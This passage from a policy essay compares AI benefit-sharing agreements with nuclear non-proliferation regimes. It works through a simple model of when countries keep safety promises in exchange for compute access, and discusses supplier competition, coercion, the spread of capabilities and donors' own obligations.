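Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann included research reactors and training, which can leave a country with useful skills and little need for further help. Most of the power programmes Miller studied needed regular deliveries of foreign fuel. Neither result is easy to interpret as cause and effect, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, and suppliers may refuse to build power stations for governments they distrust.

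Together, the studies suggest that a service the supplier must keep renewing is safer to share than equipment or skills a country can retain. For AI, this favours hosted models and rented computing power over chips and weights, although recipients have good reasons to prefer the chips and weights.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so most countries lose little by going without it. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. Expelling a country from an AI agreement could therefore hurt its hospitals and schools, which had nothing to do with the violation.

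AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a weather model or a hacking tool. Researchers have proposed building features into chips that would let a company prove how it had used the chips. O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how well these features would resist a determined government.

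Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly clear task, which is to check whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. AI inspectors would have to decide whether a model was safe enough, and governments have not even agreed on risk thresholds.

The political conditions are different too. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, and notes that the IAEA emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, he writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an exception, so governments can sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe. But governments also don't own the frontier models, so they can offer another country access only if the company that built the model agrees or the law forces it to.

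### When does keeping the promise pay?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses how governments could be sure that nobody is secretly training a frontier model, and what would persuade countries to join an agreement. A simple calculation links the two questions.

Suppose a country gains A from access and loses C by meeting its safety duties. If it cheats, inspectors catch it with probability p. If caught, it loses its access and turns to another supplier, whose offer is worth B.

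A country that keeps its promise gets A − C. A country that cheats gets A if it escapes and B if inspectors catch it, which averages (1 − p)A + pB. Keeping the promise is better when A − C is larger than that average, which simplifies to:

**p(A − B) > C**

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves.

In a simple example, access is worth 10 to a country and the safety duties reduce that value by 2. If there is no other supplier, inspectors need to catch more than 20% of cheats to deter cheating. If another supplier's offer is worth 7, a cheat risks losing only 3, so inspectors need to catch more than 67%. If the other offer is worth 8 or more, even catching every cheat is not enough. At 8, an honest member does no better than if it had taken the other offer from the start. Above 8, only countries that plan to cheat have a reason to join.

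Competition between suppliers has weakened controls before. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) found that nuclear technology spread more easily when suppliers competed, because buyers could play them off against each other. Fewer countries got what they needed for a weapons programme when suppliers formed a cartel.

AI already has competing suppliers. O'Keefe expected that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions, and Kazakhstan has since joined both an American initiative and a Chinese one. A country that loses access can also download an open-weight model only months behind the frontier. Large amounts of compute would be much harder to replace, so conditions on compute are likely to influence countries more than conditions on using a chatbot.

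However, a rival supplier may also impose strict conditions. Miller notes that the Soviet Union also used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes. In 1978 the United States began to refuse nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the main exporters, adopted the same rule in 1992.

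If the United States and China set the same minimum duties for AI, and each refused to supply countries the other had expelled, B would fall towards zero. The required detection rate would drop from 67% back towards 20%, without either country spending more on aid.

### What makes the bargain easier or harder to enforce

The table shows how the detection rate needed changes when one thing in the example changes.

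| Change to the example | No other supplier | Other offer worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 20% | 67% |
| **Access is worth 11, not 10** | 18% | 50% |
| **Duties cost 1, not 2** | 10% | 33% |
| **Donors expel only half of the cheats they catch** | 40% | Impossible |
| **Inspectors wrongly expel 10% of honest members** | 30% | 77% |
| **Donors have a 25% chance of ending access anyway** | 27% | 89% |

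Reducing the cost of a country's safety duties helps more than increasing the value of access by the same amount. A donor with a limited budget should therefore consider paying for the country's testers and inspectors before paying for more computing power. Testers and inspectors would also help the country govern AI for itself.

Detecting violations achieves little if nobody acts on them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, says there is no consensus on how to treat countries that may have broken nuclear rules. It also says the IAEA has to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve safety, without clear priorities among the three. An AI agency that both distributed compute and inspected its users would have a similar conflict, because every expulsion would make its aid programme look less successful. Giving the two jobs to separate agencies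 would reduce this conflict.

The calculation leaves out some of what a government could gain by cheating. Secretly training a model that gives it a military advantage, for example, may be worth far more than the savings on compliance. Inspectors would then need to catch many more cheats than the table indicates. A cheat may also keep some of what it received. O'Keefe worries about countries that leave the agreement and take shared chips or weights with them. Keeping chips or weights worth 7 has the same effect as an offer worth 7 from another supplier.

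Other omissions make the calculation too pessimistic. Safety duties can benefit the country that accepts them, because its own citizens use the models it tests. If that benefit outweighs the burden, the country needs help with the work more than a reward. Governments are also made up of people with different interests. Miller quotes scholars who expect nuclear power station operators to support non-proliferation rules because they want good relations with foreign suppliers. Local cloud companies might lobby for AI safety rules for the same reason.

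### Are the conditions coercive?

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways benefit-sharing could become coercive. A powerful country could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could give generously until another country's public services depended on its models, then threaten to cut off access.

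Such offers would come on top of existing inequalities. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who benefits from AI. Okolo and Raji argue that Western companies use their technological lead to dominate poorer countries' markets, often at the expense of local innovation. A donor that required recipients to use only its own cloud services would increase this dominance. The calculation also supports the objection, because anything that lowers B makes promises easier to enforce but leaves the recipient with fewer alternatives.

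The best defence of a conditional offer is that it gives a country an extra option, which the country can refuse and be no worse off. This is true only if the donor has not first taken something away. The American diffusion rule, with its caps and exceptions, would not have met this condition. Chips for Peace meets it only in part, because non-members would find it harder to get chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

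Donors could do much to meet the objection by limiting the conditions to severe risks, letting recipients help write them, and promising notice and a hearing before cutting anyone off. Some help should have no safety conditions. Connecting a village clinic to the internet, for example, doesn't help anyone build a dangerous frontier model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk projects such as internet infrastructure and specialised tools for health or farming.

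### Does sharing spread dangerous abilities?

The second objection is that donors may create the danger they want to prevent. Fuhrmann's findings suggest that even help given for harmless purposes can build dangerous skills. Dennis and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and a follower, and so encourages the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

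Donors can limit the risk of misuse by choosing what to share. A health ministry can use a hosted model with its safeguards in place. Cloud providers could check whether customers are using donated computing power to train a high-risk model. Cash carries less direct risk of misuse, although a government could spend it on chips. Donors can also share tools and information that help prevent harm. The United States shares data on objects in orbit even with China, because a satellite collision would harm everyone.

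Sharing may also reduce racing, because a country that trusts a promise of cheap access to the best models has less reason to spend billions rushing to build its own. But if the donor can withdraw that access at any time, a cautious government may build its own model anyway. Controls that let the donor cut off access help limit misuse, but they also make the promise less effective at preventing a race.

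### Are the donors the larger risk?

The most serious objection is that conditional sharing puts the duties on the wrong countries. The companies that build the most dangerous models are mostly American and Chinese. An agreement that sent inspectors to Nairobi but let companies in California regulate themselves would miss most of the risk. The nuclear treaty is not an encouraging precedent. Dennis and colleagues say its unequal treatment of countries with and without nuclear weapons has become increasingly contentious.

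The best reply is for donors to accept the safety duties first. In O'Keefe's plan, every member, including the United States, has to regulate its own frontier companies. Poorer members would then receive protection from other countries' models as well as access to them. This is much fairer than a bargain in which only recipients make safety promises.

Such an exchange would still be hard to enforce. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their leading companies, or develop frontier systems themselves. Recipients can't punish the United States by cutting off its chip supply, because the chips are American. In the calculation, a donor that would lose 1 if expelled but save 2 by ignoring its duties has no reason to comply, even if inspectors always catch it.

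Donors can also break their promises to share. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Recipients have less reason to keep their own promises if a donor seems likely to do this again, as the last row of the table shows.

Recipients would need some leverage of their own. Donors could pay several years' contributions into an independent fund in advance and forfeit the money if they broke their commitments. Recipients could also agree not to use a model in public services until it passes a shared safety test. This would matter to American companies, because most of their users live abroad. The current American administration is unlikely to accept such a fund, but large buyers such as Brazil, India and Indonesia could together introduce the test without its permission.
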